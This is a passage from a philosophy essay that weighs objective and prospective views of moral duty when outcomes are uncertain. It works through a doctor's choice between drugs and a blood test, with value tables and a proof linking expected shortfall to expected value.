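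Prospectivists who accept this extension can therefore hold that people have a duty to inquire into moral questions, and can estimate how much inquiry is worth. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss the value of moral information along these lines in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). That value depends on whether an answer might change what the agent does. A hospital committee unsure how to weigh a year of life for a young patient against a year for an old one has much more reason to study the question if it is about to ration a drug than if there is enough for everyone.

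Much moral inquiry consists of thinking rather than making new observations. *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, treats moral reasoning as relevantly similar to gathering evidence, and cites Good's theorem to explain why it is worth doing. But the standard theory of probability, which Good used, requires a rational agent to be certain of every logical truth, so she could learn nothing by working out what follows from her beliefs. Pettigrew adopts Ian Hacking's proposal to drop this requirement. An agent can then be unsure whether a conclusion follows from her beliefs, and learn something by working it out.

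A more practical difficulty is that the value of inquiry depends on how uncertain the agent is. Littlejohn describes a father who must choose between two vaccines, one of which gives his daughter extra protection against a sexually transmitted infection. The father counts this protection against the vaccine because he is certain that she should face the risk as a deterrent to premarital sex. If he is certain, then by his own reckoning no moral inquiry could change his choice, and the value of inquiring is zero. Yet he seems to need moral inquiry more than most people do. A prospectivist can reply that his duty depends on the confidence his evidence supports, and that it does not support certainty. Prospectivists disagree about which evidence counts, and some versions of the view cannot give this answer.

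### Investigating whether to investigate

A critic might object that a duty to investigate leads to a regress. If Jill ought to find out which drug is the cure before she prescribes, perhaps she also ought to find out how accurate the test is before she orders it, and how reliable the manufacturer's figures are before she looks them up, and so on, so that she never treats John.

Prospectivists can reply that the agent's present evidence determines what she ought to do now. In *What Kind of Perspectivism?* (2018), Kiesewetter describes Zimmerman as holding that this evidence determines the prospective value of her options. Jill therefore has a definite duty before she learns anything more. Looking up the test's accuracy is one of her options, and her present evidence determines its prospective value too.

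Suppose ordering the test lowers the value of the outcome by 4, and Jill thinks the test is equally likely to be perfect or only 80 per cent accurate. On average it is 90 per cent accurate, so she ought not to order it on what she now knows. But she could first read the leaflet to find out how accurate it is. If the test is perfect she will order it, which is worth 46, and if not she will give A, which is worth 40. The average is 43, so reading the leaflet is worth 3 more than giving A straight away. If reading it takes only a minute, she ought to read it, and she doesn't have to investigate first whether to do so.

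The value of information also limits how long the chain can be. Perfect information about the drugs is worth 10, so no series of inquiries into which drug to give can be worth more in total. If each step lowers expected value by at least 1, a plan on which Jill expects to take ten or more steps is no better than giving A at once.

The reply is less secure when working out the values itself takes time and effort. Lin describes this difficulty in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*. Before making a decision, a person can ask whether she has considered enough alternatives and which decision rule to use. Answering those questions is a further decision, which raises the same questions again. People do stop at some point, and the problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop.

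Littlejohn gives a case that shows why this matters for prospectivism. A patient is ill, and the safe drug is worth 40. Of two other drugs, one cures quickly, which is worth 80, and the other kills slowly, which is worth −200. An old statistics professor will tell the doctor which drug cures if she can solve a probability puzzle. If her answer is wrong, he will flip a mental coin to decide whether to tell her the truth. She has all the facts she needs to solve the puzzle, and her answer, 75 per cent, is correct. In one sense, then, her evidence settles which drug is the cure. But Littlejohn thinks someone poor at mathematics would be crazy to rely on her own answer.

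A prospectivist can take into account the doctor's evidence about her own reliability. If her justified confidence that her answer is right is *q*, the professor's advice is correct with probability (1 + *q*)/2, and following it is worth 140*q* − 60. This exceeds 40 only if *q* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Littlejohn worries that overconfident people would then have a duty to gamble. This follows if duty depends on their actual confidence, but not if it depends on the confidence they are justified in having.

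Zimmerman accepted a similar point in response to Smith. Her example, as the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells it, is a doctor, Harry, whose evidence fixes the probabilities for three treatments but who has no time to work them out. A reliable colleague tells him that the treatment with the least terrible side effect isn't the one with the highest value given those probabilities. If Harry is conscientious, he will still choose the treatment with the least terrible side effect. Zimmerman now holds that duty depends on the justified degrees of belief an agent has actually formed.

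This change makes working out probabilities a kind of investigation. Harry's unfinished calculation is like a test he hasn't run, and whether he ought to finish it depends on what he already has reason to believe about how long it will take and how much it might change. The regress stops once he has a justified estimate of this kind, even a rough one that he didn't reach by calculation. Pettigrew's version of an example by Jane Friedman shows how rough it can be. A glazier is counting the windows of the Chrysler Building for a lucrative bid when she overhears someone say which way Madison Avenue runs. She could work out which way Park Avenue runs, but it isn't worth losing count. If she overheard someone complaining of numbness in the face and blurred vision, she ought to stop counting and think, because she already has a sense that the symptoms might be serious, although she doesn't yet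 know why.

This answer works for people who have such a sense. It is less helpful for someone who has no idea whether more thought would be useful. According to the review, Zimmerman's view needs some principle that doesn't use probabilities to handle her case. She also can't solve the problem by ceasing to worry about it. In the essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, a doctor is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child, but prescribes it after a large swig of coffee gives her a rush of confidence. She is as reckless as a doctor who prescribes it while still in doubt.

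## The objectivist reply that checking is wise but not required

If Jill skips the blood test and gives John drug B on a guess, an objectivist can say that she was reckless and that he has good reason to be angry with her. But since B was the cure, giving it was still what she ought to have done. Whether someone acted wrongly and whether she deserves blame are separate questions. On this reply, people who think Jill has a duty to test are right that she would be to blame for not testing, but they mistake this for a duty.

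### Duty and blame

Later objectivists have relied heavily on this distinction of Moore's. Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, counts Judith Jarvis Thomson and Fred Feldman among them. Thomson particularly needed it because, as Zimmerman notes, she held that the "ought" of advice has only one sense. An objectivist who agrees with her can't say that Jill ought to test in a second sense of the word, so they must explain the appeal of testing in another way, and blame is the obvious candidate.

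Graham illustrates the distinction with someone who leaves a party in another guest's jacket, which looks exactly like his own. He violates the owner's rights, although he could not have known, and nobody should be indignant with him. In another example, Gomez is looking for her wallet in the dark, and Chen flips a light switch to help her. All of Chen's evidence indicates that this is harmless, but someone has wired the switch to a bomb, and twenty people die. Objectivists hold that Chen acted wrongly but is not to blame. Graham writes that for them "blameless wrongdoing is ubiquitous". He adds that Chen would deserve blame for *not* flipping the switch, even though she would avoid a terrible wrong, since as far as she knew she would be refusing to give help that required no sacrifice.

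Jill's case has the same pattern. She does something slightly wrong but blameless if she tests, and she does her duty but deserves a good deal of blame if she guesses and gives B. For Graham, a person is blameworthy for an act if guilt, resentment or indignation would be a fitting response to it. An objectivist can therefore agree that John should resent Jill's guess even though it cured him, and deny only that his resentment means she failed in a duty.

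Spelman is not convinced that wrongness and blame can be separated like this. Someone who takes the wrong jacket has made a mistake, but so has someone who takes a wrong turn on the way to the party, and that isn't a moral wrong. If the guest notices the error on the way to his car and returns the jacket, he doesn't seem to owe the owner compensation, as he presumably would if he had violated a right. An objectivist can answer that the guest has an excuse, but Spelman doubts that morality needs excuses. On Spelman's view, the law needs them because legislators can't write rules that are never too demanding, and moral rules don't have this flaw. This argument seems too quick, because people excuse each other for things done in panic or exhaustion without thinking those things were permissible.

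Spelman's objection to Graham's other kind of case, in which someone deserves blame for doing what is right, bears more closely on checking. Graham imagines a person who amputates a friend's gangrenous leg at the friend's request, but does it to cause pain. Spelman replies that she is to blame for her motive and not for the amputation, since nobody who was unaware of the motive would blame her. This reply doesn't work for Jill. Her motive for guessing may be good, since she may simply want John to be completely cured. People would still blame her for giving him an untested drug when a test was available. So the objectivist has to hold that Jill is to blame for the very act she ought to do. That isn't contradictory, but it is harder to accept than the jacket case.

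Appealing to blame also does little to help Jill decide what to do. If the only reason to test is that people would blame her for not testing, she would be testing to protect herself, whereas a good doctor tests for her patient's sake. The objectivist needs to explain why someone who cares about doing right would order a test when she knows that ordering it is wrong.

### Small wrongs and grave ones

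Graham gave such an explanation in 2010. Zimmerman's conscientious person rules out any option that she believes to be wrong. Graham thinks this is a poor picture of conscience. He argues in *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* that a conscientious person's concern not to act wrongly varies with how wrong each of her options is. She cares much more about not killing John than about not leaving him with a partial cure, so she will knowingly do a small wrong if every other option carries too great a risk of a terrible one.

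The two pictures agree in most cases. Someone who can tell which act is right will do it, whether she uses wrongness as a filter or weighs it. The pictures differ only when she can't identify a right act but can identify one that is slightly wrong. Jill is in this position with both drug A and the test. Graham's picture also explains why a person who has to choose between two wrongs would normally choose the lesser, which the filter leaves unexplained. This choice suggests that conscience is sensitive to degrees of wrongness.

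Graham does not tie his account to consequentialism, but consequentialists can measure how wrong an act is by its shortfall, the difference between the value of the best act open to the agent and the value of the act she does. *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better* starts from a measure of this kind, on which the best act always has zero wrongness, and then also takes into account how difficult the better acts are. Leaving difficulty aside, the shortfall of each of Jill's options is 50 minus the option's value, because the best act is worth 50 whichever drug is the cure.

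| What Jill does | Shortfall if B is the cure | Shortfall if C is the cure | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then gives the cure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gives no drug | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gives B | 0 | 150 | 75 |
| Gives C | 150 | 0 | 75 |

If Jill orders the test, she is certain to do wrong, but the size of the wrong is only 4. If she gives B, she has an even chance of doing nothing wrong and an even chance of doing a wrong of 150, which averages 75. If her concern is proportional to the size of the wrong, she will order the test, or give A if there is no test. The objectivist can explain both choices while still claiming that she ought to give B.

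### Why shortfall and expected value always agree

This ranking matches the prospective one, and the match is no accident of Zimmerman's figures. Let *P*(*s*) be the probability of state *s*, let *V*(*a*, *s*) be the value of act *a* in that state, and let *M*(*s*) be the value of the best act in that state. The expected shortfall of *a* is

Σₛ *P*(*s*) · [*M*(*s*) − *V*(*a*, *s*)] = Σₛ *P*(*s*) · *M*(*s*) − Σₛ *P*(*s*) · *V*(*a*, *s*)

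The last term is the expected value of *a*. The term before it is the value of the best act in each state, averaged across the states, which is the same for every option because it does not depend on *a*. Expected shortfall is therefore a constant minus expected value, so the act with the lowest expected shortfall always has the highest expected value. In Jill's case the constant is 50, and the expected shortfalls in the table are 50 − 46, 50 − 40, 50 − 0 and 50 − (−25). The proof assumes that the agent's choice does not affect how likely each state is, which is true of Jill because nothing she does can change which drug is the cure.

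The result holds even when the value of the best act varies from state to state. For the driver at Mason's junction, with the same values as before, stopping falls short of the best act by 5 if the road is empty, and speeding through falls short by 10,000 if a car is coming. With a one in a thousand chance of a crash, the expected shortfall is about 5 for stopping and 10 for speeding through, so a driver who follows Graham will stop. With a chance of one in ten thousand, the figures are about 5 and 1, and she will drive on. A prospectivist would choose the same act in both cases.

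Graham's reply therefore also explains when checking is worthwhile. Without a test, the lowest expected shortfall Jill can achieve is 10, from drug A. A perfect test with no drawbacks would reduce it to 0, so its value is again 10. The two measures also agree about imperfect tests. The objectivist can accept the prospectivist's account of when to check and when to stop, while denying that Jill has a duty to follow it.

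### Is the disagreement only about words?

According to Smith, Zimmerman replied in his 2014 book that Graham's objectivism and his own prospectivism differ only in terminology. Graham's conscientious person does what Zimmerman says she ought to do, but Graham declines to say that she ought to do it.

In 2018 Smith turned this into a dilemma. Graham's conscientious person balances fulfilling her obligations against avoiding the worst wrongs. Smith argues that if this balance sometimes leads that person to a different act from the one Zimmerman's theory requires, Graham's recommendations are implausible. If it never does, Graham's theory is no serious challenge to Zimmerman's.

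The blood test shows how an implausible recommendation could arise. Suppose earlier tests have made Jill 99 per cent sure that B is the cure, and a further test would settle the matter at a loss of 1. Giving B now has an expected loss of 0.01 × 150 = 1.5, so she should test first. But suppose she also cares about whether she acts wrongly, and counts any wrong act, however small, as an extra loss of 1. Testing then has a total loss of 2, because it is certain to be wrong, while giving B has an expected loss of about 1.5, because it is almost certain to be right. She will therefore skip the test, accepting a one in a hundred chance of killing John to avoid a certain but minor wrong.

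Some departures from expected value are more attractive. A conscientious person might give extra weight to grave wrongs, for example by squaring each shortfall. Suppose a test that is right 97 per cent of the time points to B. The expected shortfall is 4.5 for B and 10 for A, but the squared shortfalls average 675 for B and 100 for A, so she will give A. Many doctors would agree that a 3 per cent risk of death is too great to accept for clearing up a skin complaint. Smith's charge of implausibility seems weaker here. But Zimmerman's "best bet" need not maximise expected value either, so he could adopt the same weights.

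Prospectivists can take any rule that Graham's conscientious person might follow and hold that she ought to do whatever it selects. She would then act the same way under either theory, so no example about what a careful person would do can decide between them. This is awkward for Graham if he wanted a rival to Zimmerman's account of how to act under uncertainty. Zimmerman has a problem too, because he hoped to refute the objective view by pointing to what a conscientious doctor would do, and Graham has explained why she would do it.

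### What kind of "ought" tells Jill to test

Jill will naturally conclude "I ought to test", and Graham has to explain what this means if testing is not what she morally ought to do. *Moral Decision Guides* (Smith 2022) traces two versions of his answer. In 2010 he held that her "ought" is a pragmatic one about means and ends, in the sense that a person ought to do whatever the correct decision theory selects, given her own preferences and the probabilities she assigns. The devil might use the same "ought" in deciding to cause a plague instead of an earthquake, because a plague will cause more suffering. Jill's "ought" sounds moral only because her goals are moral.

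Smith objects that people's moral duties don't depend on their goals. Even if Jill had no interest in acting morally, we would say that she ought to give the safe drug. The objection is especially damaging in cases of checking, since many people fail to check because they don't care enough. A doctor who wants only to get home early may have no pragmatic reason to order a blood test. On Graham's first version, it would then be false that she ought to order it, even though people who insist on a duty to check have doctors just like her in mind.

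Smith also thinks that Graham has brought back a problem he wanted to avoid. Graham rejects separate objective and subjective moral "oughts" because someone making a decision needs a single answer. Yet he distinguishes an objective from a subjective pragmatic "ought", and in the subjective pragmatic sense Jill ought to do the test, while morally she ought not to.

Graham later revised his account. "Jill ought to give the safe drug" now means that giving it would be rational for her if she had the goals she ideally ought to have, which are those of a conscientious person. This deals with the case of the doctor who wants to get home early. Smith replies that ideals can also be financial, athletic or prudential, and that the statement about Jill must involve a moral one. In her view, this makes the "ought" moral after all.

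Graham could answer that the goals are moral but the step from goals to action is a matter of ordinary rationality, which is the same for doctors, investors and devils. This is a fair point about where the rule comes from, but he has now accepted that every doctor in Jill's position ought to test, whatever she wants, because a moral person would care about the patient. He has also accepted that a doctor who doesn't test deserves blame. Most people would call this requirement a moral duty, and it is hard to see what someone who rejects that label would still be denying.

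### Lucky and unlucky guesses

The two theories still describe Jill's conduct differently after the fact, even when they agree on how to advise her beforehand.

| What Jill does | Objective view with Graham's reply | Prospective view |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, then gives B | Slightly wrong, not to blame | Right |
| Guesses B and cures John | Right, but to blame | Seriously wrong, and to blame |
| Guesses C and kills John | Gravely wrong, and to blame | As wrong as guessing B |

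If two doctors both skip the test and guess, and one happens to give B and the other C, an objectivist says that the lucky one did her duty and the unlucky one committed a grave wrong. A prospectivist says that they did equally wrong, since each gave up 71 in expected value compared with testing. The dead patient's family has a complaint that the cured patient doesn't have, and the objectivist can explain this by saying that only one doctor wronged her patient. The prospectivist has to say that the unlucky doctor's act had a much worse outcome but was no more wrong. On the prospectivist's side, a hospital that discovered both guesses would want to tell both doctors the same thing about how they ought to have behaved.

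Graham denies that such disagreements are verbal. He thinks both sides are discussing the same notion of wrongness, the one that ultimately concerns a conscientious person when she asks herself what it would be wrong to do. Graham (2024) uses this concern in *Subjectivism and the morally conscientious person's concern to avoid acting wrongly* to argue that wrongness cannot depend solely on the agent's state of mind. His main positive argument for objectivism, which concerns advice from someone who knows more than the agent, also relies on what the agent wants to find out when she asks what she ought to do.

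How much this matters depends on the rest of one's moral theory. Graham notes that a conscientious person need not care about maximising value unless she is a consequentialist. If wrongs are basically violations of rights, as the jacket example suggests, it matters a good deal whether someone can violate a right without having any way to know. A consequentialist ultimately cares about how things go for John. Whether she describes this concern as wanting to avoid large shortfalls or as wanting to choose the act with the best prospects, it will lead her to order the test. So the dispute between consequentialists is mostly about which standard the words "ought" and "wrong" should express. The prospective standard fits these words better where checking is concerned, because people use them to criticise a careless act whether or not it did any harm.

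### Can the objective view guide anyone?

Smith points out that objectivism alone implies nothing about how to act under risk, and that Graham gets his recommendation only by adding something to it. Critics have long complained that a moral theory ought to guide action and that the objective view can't. Graham replies that they seldom explain who must be able to use a theory, or how. A small child with no concept of wrongness can't use any theory, and neither can someone who makes a logical mistake whenever she applies a principle.

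Graham also argues that people do use objective theories when they are uncertain. Suppose someone who cares only about her own well-being comes to accept hedonism, on which her well-being depends on her actual pleasures and pains, not on her evidence. She can still work out how pleasant each possible outcome would be and use a sensible decision theory to choose. It seems that she has used hedonism to decide, and that a conscientious person could use an objective moral theory in the same way. A critic might object that this person has used a decision theory as well as the moral theory. Graham answers that applying a subjective theory also takes something beyond the theory itself, since it requires some deductive reasoning.

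The comparison with deduction is not quite right. A person uses deduction to get from a theory and some facts to the conclusion that she ought to do a certain act, but Jill uses decision theory to get from the belief that testing is wrong to the decision to test. The comparison with hedonism is closer, but it weakens the objectivist's position. Hedonism is a theory of what is good for someone, and she needs a further principle for how to pursue it. If the objective view guides Jill in the same way, it is a theory of how good or bad her possible acts would be, and she needs the further principle to decide what to do. Prospectivists can accept such a theory, since they already agree that B would be the best drug.

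Philip Fox takes the complaint about guidance further in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*. Graham accepts Fox's premise that a theory can sometimes guide action correctly. Fox argues in four steps that objectivism rules this out.

1. To be correctly guided by a theory, a person must believe that some fact is a decisive reason for her act, and must believe this for what the theory counts as the right reason. Someone who repays a loan because God commands people to keep promises is not guided by Kant's ethics, even if Kant's ethics also requires her to repay it.
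2. If objectivism is true of action, it is true of belief as well. Whether a person may believe something then depends on whether it is true, whatever her evidence.
3. In that case evidence never makes a difference to what she may believe. The only reason to believe a claim about what she ought to do is that the claim is true.
4. Nobody can believe such a claim for that reason. People have to rely on evidence for it, and so they never believe it for the right reason.

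An objectivist will probably reject step 2 and say that what we ought to believe depends on our evidence, while what we ought to do depends on the facts. Fox gives three reasons against this combination. First, "ought" seems to express the same notion in both cases. Second, arguments from advice, which many objectivists rely on, would support objectivism about belief too. Third, a person who did everything she ought could end up irrational. If Jill's evidence strongly but misleadingly suggested that C was the cure, she ought to believe that she ought to give C, yet she ought not to intend to give it.

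This last consideration won't trouble most objectivists, who already hold that Jill does what she ought if she gives B on a guess, even though doing so is irrational. Fox's other two reasons are stronger. An objectivist who separates action from belief has to explain why a doctor's evidence determines what she ought to think about the drugs but has no bearing on which one she ought to give. Perhaps he can reply that belief aims at truth, which we can pursue only through evidence. A prospectivist will answer that evidence is also the only way to pursue acting well.

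Other philosophers argue from guidance using stronger assumptions. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, by Way and Whiting, sets out their argument. If a person ought to do something, she must be able to do it for the reasons that make it her duty. She can do this only if she knows those reasons, so what she ought to do depends only on reasons she knows. If this is sound, Jill has no duty to give B until she finds out that it is the cure.

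Way and Whiting reply that "able" has two meanings. A tennis player on a plane with her racket in the hold is able to serve in the sense that she has the skill, but not in the sense that she can serve there and then. In the first sense, Jill is able to give a drug because it is the cure, as she would if she knew which one it was. An objectivist can accept that duty requires this general ability. The argument rules out objectivism only if duty requires an ability to act for the right reasons here and now.

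Errol Lord defends the stronger claim by arguing that nobody can have a duty that she has no way of fulfilling with credit. Way and Whiting answer with a counterexample. A patient has a painful and fatal disease, and a doctor believes she can give either a cure or a painkiller, but in fact something prevents her from giving the cure. She gives the painkiller. People have no duty to do what they can't do, as Lord's side must accept, so her duty was to give the painkiller. Yet she deserves no credit, because as far as she knew she was leaving the patient to die.

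Lord's defenders might say that her duty was to *try* to give the cure. Way and Whiting reply first by imagining that she can't try, and second by changing the figures. Suppose that saving the patient is worth 1, relieving the pain is worth 0.8, and on what she knows there is a 0.7 chance that she can give the cure. The painkiller then has the higher expected value, but they think she would still be callous to give it when she reasonably believes that she can save a life. The second reply is less persuasive, since anyone who really thought that pain relief was worth four-fifths of a life would not find her callous. The original case is enough to show that doing one's duty and deserving credit don't always go together.

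Way and Whiting are not defending objectivism, and they set aside cases like Jackson's. Their distinction does help an objectivist to say that Jill could have a duty to give B without knowing that B is the cure. But the blood test makes this duty seem odd. The objective view requires Jill to give B at once, which she could do only by guessing. The test would give her the knowledge she needs to give B for the reason that it is the cure, but by the time she has the result, it is too late to give B at once.

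## The objectivist reply that checking is a duty derived from later acts

Graham explains why a conscientious doctor would order the test, but he gives up the claim that she has a duty to order it. Other objectivists can try to keep the duty by deriving it from what the doctor does afterwards. Swenson gives the example of someone who has to collect a friend from the airport at 9:30 and will get there in time only if she leaves home before 8:45. She has a duty to leave before then because leaving will lead her to fulfil her duty at the airport. Checking might be a duty for the same reason, since a doctor who looks up a drug tonight may prescribe the right one tomorrow as a result.

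Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, states a principle of this kind for objective theories. She is concerned with theories based on duties, so she uses "deontic value", the weight of a duty. Saving a life has more of it than keeping a minor promise. On her principle, an agent has a derived duty to get information if and only if getting it would lead her to produce the most deontic value afterwards, usually by carrying out the duties she would then have. A consequentialist can replace deontic value with the value of outcomes. Smith argues that theories based on the agent's beliefs cannot use a similar principle.

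The duty is only "prima facie", meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. One is the trouble of inquiring, since the principle counts only what the agent produces after the inquiry. The duty depends on what the information would in fact lead her to do, not on her expectations.

### The night before

Suppose the hospital pharmacy is closed until morning. Jill must treat John when it opens, and tonight she can either read the journals or sleep. If she reads, she will learn that B is the cure and give it to him, though her lost sleep will reduce the value of the outcome by 4, as the delay for the blood test did. If she sleeps, she will know no more in the morning than she does now, and because she is careful she will give him A.

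| Tonight and tomorrow | Value | Would Jill carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, then gives B | 46 | Yes, if she reads |
| Sleeps, then gives A | 40 | Yes, if she sleeps |
| Sleeps, then gives B | 50 | No, though she could |
| Sleeps, then gives C | −100 | No, though she could |

Whether an objectivist can say that Jill ought to read depends on how he relates present duty to later acts. The usual example is Smith's Professor Procrastinate, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A student asks Procrastinate to review a paper. If she agreed and wrote the review, the student would get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. But if she agrees, she will in fact never write the review, and the student will get no job.

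Actualists think Procrastinate ought to decline. According to Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, actualists hold that an agent ought to do an act if and only if what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did anything else open to her at that time. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do an act if and only if it is part of the best series of acts she can do from then on. They think Procrastinate ought to agree, because she could agree and then write the review.

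An actualist will tell Jill to read, since reading would lead to an outcome worth 46 and sleeping to one worth 40. A possibilist will tell her to sleep, because the best series of acts open to her is to sleep and then give B, which is worth 50.

The possibilist verdict is harder to accept for Jill than for Procrastinate. Possibilists complain that actualism lets people escape duties by having bad characters, and Procrastinate does seem to be using her laziness as an excuse. But Jill would give A in the morning because she doesn't want to kill John. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that ignorance, as well as bad character, can explain why someone would not do the best later act, but it focuses on character because most of the disagreement seems to come from those cases. A possibilist can add that Jill has a *conditional* duty to read, given that she won't give B if she sleeps. Her unconditional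 duty would still be to sleep well and gamble in the morning.

Actualism gives the right answer here, but for a strange reason. To an objectivist, giving A to John would be wrong, so Jill ought to read because she would otherwise act wrongly in the morning. This treats her like someone who ought to decline an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding because he would get drunk and ruin it. But Jill would only be doing what any careful doctor would do.

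An actualist would say that a reckless doctor who would sleep, guess in the morning and happen to pick B ought to sleep, because that would lead to 50. If he would happen to pick C, he ought to read. So the careful doctor has a duty to read, while the reckless doctor's duty depends on which packet he would pick.

Even Jill has this duty only if nothing else she could do tonight would lead to John's getting B in the morning. Suppose she could leave a written order for a nurse to give him B when the pharmacy opens. Writing the order and going to bed would be worth 50, and she could do both tonight, so the actualist would have to prefer that to reading. The same is true if Jill could make up her mind to give B and stick to it.

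Cohen and Timmerman describe securitism, a modified form of actualism that compares the courses of action an agent can secure by what she does now. For a securitist, Jill ought to read if her resolve to give B would fail by morning. If it would hold, she ought to resolve to give B and go to sleep. It seems perverse that she could escape a duty to read by being more willing to gamble with John's life.

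### When Jill can treat at once

Now suppose the pharmacy is open, so Jill can either give John any of the drugs immediately or read first, again with a loss of 4. Smith's principle still gives her a prima facie duty to read, because she would then give B, the best drug. But giving B immediately does John as much good without the loss, so her duty to do that outweighs her duty to read, as the earlier proof about immediate choices implies.

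Actualism doesn't help here, because it takes account of what Jill would do *after* the act in question, and nothing she would do after giving B would spoil the cure. She would not give B, but that has no bearing on whether she ought to. Cohen and Timmerman point out that nobody in the debate thinks an agent's present duty depends on what she would do next in the circumstances she is already in. If it did, a thief who was going to take a purse would have no duty to leave it alone.

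An objectivist might reply that we should compare reading with *not reading*. If Jill doesn't read, she will give A, which is worth 40, so reading is better. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended a version of actualism that allows comparisons like this. On their version, though, Jill would also have a duty to give B at once, since that is better than anything else she could do, and she can't fulfil both duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds the same problem in Procrastinate's case. She ought to decline, because declining would turn out better than agreeing, but she also ought to agree and write the review, because that would be better still.

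Smith, who then published as Holly Goldman, dealt with a related difficulty by requiring that options be fully specified. "Not reading" is not fully specified, because Jill could give A, B, C or nothing without reading. Once an objectivist lists these separately, giving B is the best option and Jill no longer has a duty to read.

So on the objective view, Jill has a duty to read the journals when the pharmacy is closed but not when it is open. John's illness, the drugs, the journals and Jill's ignorance are the same in both cases. If anything, she has more reason to read when the pharmacy is open, because she could then kill John tonight by mistake.

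### Which duties to check this saves

Even when the choice comes later, checking has to make a difference. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the journals identify the cure. If they don't, Jill will give A after a bad night, which is worth 36. The expected value of reading is 0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 36 = 42, so a prospectivist will say she ought to read. An actualist objectivist will say Jill ought to read if the journals identify the cure and sleep if they don't, but she can't tell which until she has read them.

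Most everyday checks find no problem. A nurse who looks up a patient's allergies before an injection usually finds none and gives the injection she would have given anyway. In such a case, if looking them up took any trouble and had no other benefit, the objectivist has to say that she had no duty to do it. He can say that she has a duty to look only when the patient is allergic to the drug she would otherwise have given, and only if she could not simply give the right drug without looking.

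A better objectivist reply is that the nurse could form a habit of looking up allergies, which would probably prevent some serious mistakes over her career. Forming the habit could then be objectively best, and she would have a derived duty to form it. But she would still have no duty to look on days when the patient has no allergies. On those days she ought to skip the check if she can do so without weakening the habit, though she has no way of telling which days they are.

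| Check | Actualist objectivist | Possibilist objectivist | Prospectivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan without which a surgeon cannot place a needle | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| Reading tonight, when the journals identify the cure | Duty | No duty | Duty |
| Reading tonight, when the journals turn out not to help | No duty | No duty | Duty, if they were likely enough to help |
| Looking up allergies, when the patient has none | No duty | No duty | Duty, if the risk is large enough |
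| Reading or testing, when Jill can give B at once | No duty | No duty | Duty |

The table assumes that each check takes some trouble, that the surgeon will use the scan well, and that Jill could not arrange tonight for John to get B. The scan is the only check in the table that every objectivist can require, because it gives the surgeon the control she needs to place the needle. Objectivists would be in a much stronger position if they could say that Jill's ignorance also deprives her of an ability.

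### Can Jill give the cure?

Objectivists could use an argument from Frances Howard-Snyder, although she meant it as an objection to their view. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997), she imagines that something important depends on her beating the chess champion Anatoly Karpov. She can physically make each of the moves in many possible sequences, at least one of which would beat him, but she can't beat Karpov. She thinks that most of us are in the same position when we try to produce the best consequences. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

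1. According to objective consequentialism, people always ought to produce the best consequences.
2. Often they cannot do this, because they don't know how.
3. People have a duty to do something only if they can do it.
4. So objective consequentialism is false.

An objectivist could accept the second and third steps and use them to narrow Jill's options. Jill doesn't know which drug is the cure, so she can't cure John at once, just as Howard-Snyder can't beat Karpov. She can cure him if she does the blood test first. Testing and then giving the cure would be her best option, so she would have an objective duty to test.

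The argument depends on what it takes to be able to do something. In one note, Howard-Snyder suggests that it may be enough if choosing to do it makes success very likely. Her example is the tennis player Pete Sampras, who can ace most opponents although he doesn't succeed every time. Without the test, Jill would have only an even chance of curing John, so by this standard she can't cure him. In a later note, Howard-Snyder says only that trying must significantly raise the chance of success. Jill meets that weaker standard, since trying would raise John's chance of a cure from zero to a half. Because she has only two packets to choose from, her ignorance limits her much less than a weak chess player's ignorance does.

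Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, makes two objections to Howard-Snyder's argument. He compares producing the best consequences to opening a safe without knowing the combination. First, he argues that there is a good sense in which an agent can open the safe, because she can dial any ten digits, including the right ten, and dialling those would open it. Second, he argues that objective consequentialists don't need this claim, because they require the particular act that would in fact have the best consequences. Here that act is dialling those ten digits, which she can certainly do.

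In *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, Andrić (2016) sides with Howard-Snyder on the first point. He argues that by Carlson's standard any of us could write an article explaining how to cure AIDS, since we could type the right words in the right order. Ordinary morality would then require us to write it, which it plainly does not.

Andrić thinks Carlson's second objection is on the right lines but needs further work. Howard-Snyder had answered it with a dilemma. If the duty is to do whatever act has the best consequences, ignorant people still can't obey it. If people instead have separate duties to make certain moves, dial certain digits or take two steps to the left, the theory becomes an enormous list of duties with nothing in common. Andrić accepts the list. He says the weak player's duty is to play the particular moves that would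 win, starting with the king's pawn, and she is able to play them. The general statement that an act is obligatory if and only if it has the best consequences unifies the list by explaining why each act on it is a duty, but it is not a further duty that she has to obey.

This seems to me a convincing defence of objective consequentialism against Howard-Snyder's argument, but it doesn't help an objectivist who wants Jill to test. On Andrić's account, Jill's duty is to *give B*, which she can do by opening the packet marked B. It doesn't matter that she would not be likely to cure John if she tried, because curing him is not the duty.

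Andrić does not think that objective consequentialism is secure either. He distinguishes not knowing *how* to do one's duty from not knowing *which* act it is, and thinks that the objective view ultimately cannot cope with the latter. In a later chapter, he argues that the considerations behind "ought implies can" also explain why people can't have some of the duties that objective consequentialism gives them. On this approach, if it is too much to expect someone without the combination to open a safe, it is also too much to expect her to dial the right ten digits. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, Qizilbash (1999) similarly thinks that considerations about what people can do discredit the theory even when it covers only acts they can perform.

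### Removing B from Jill's options

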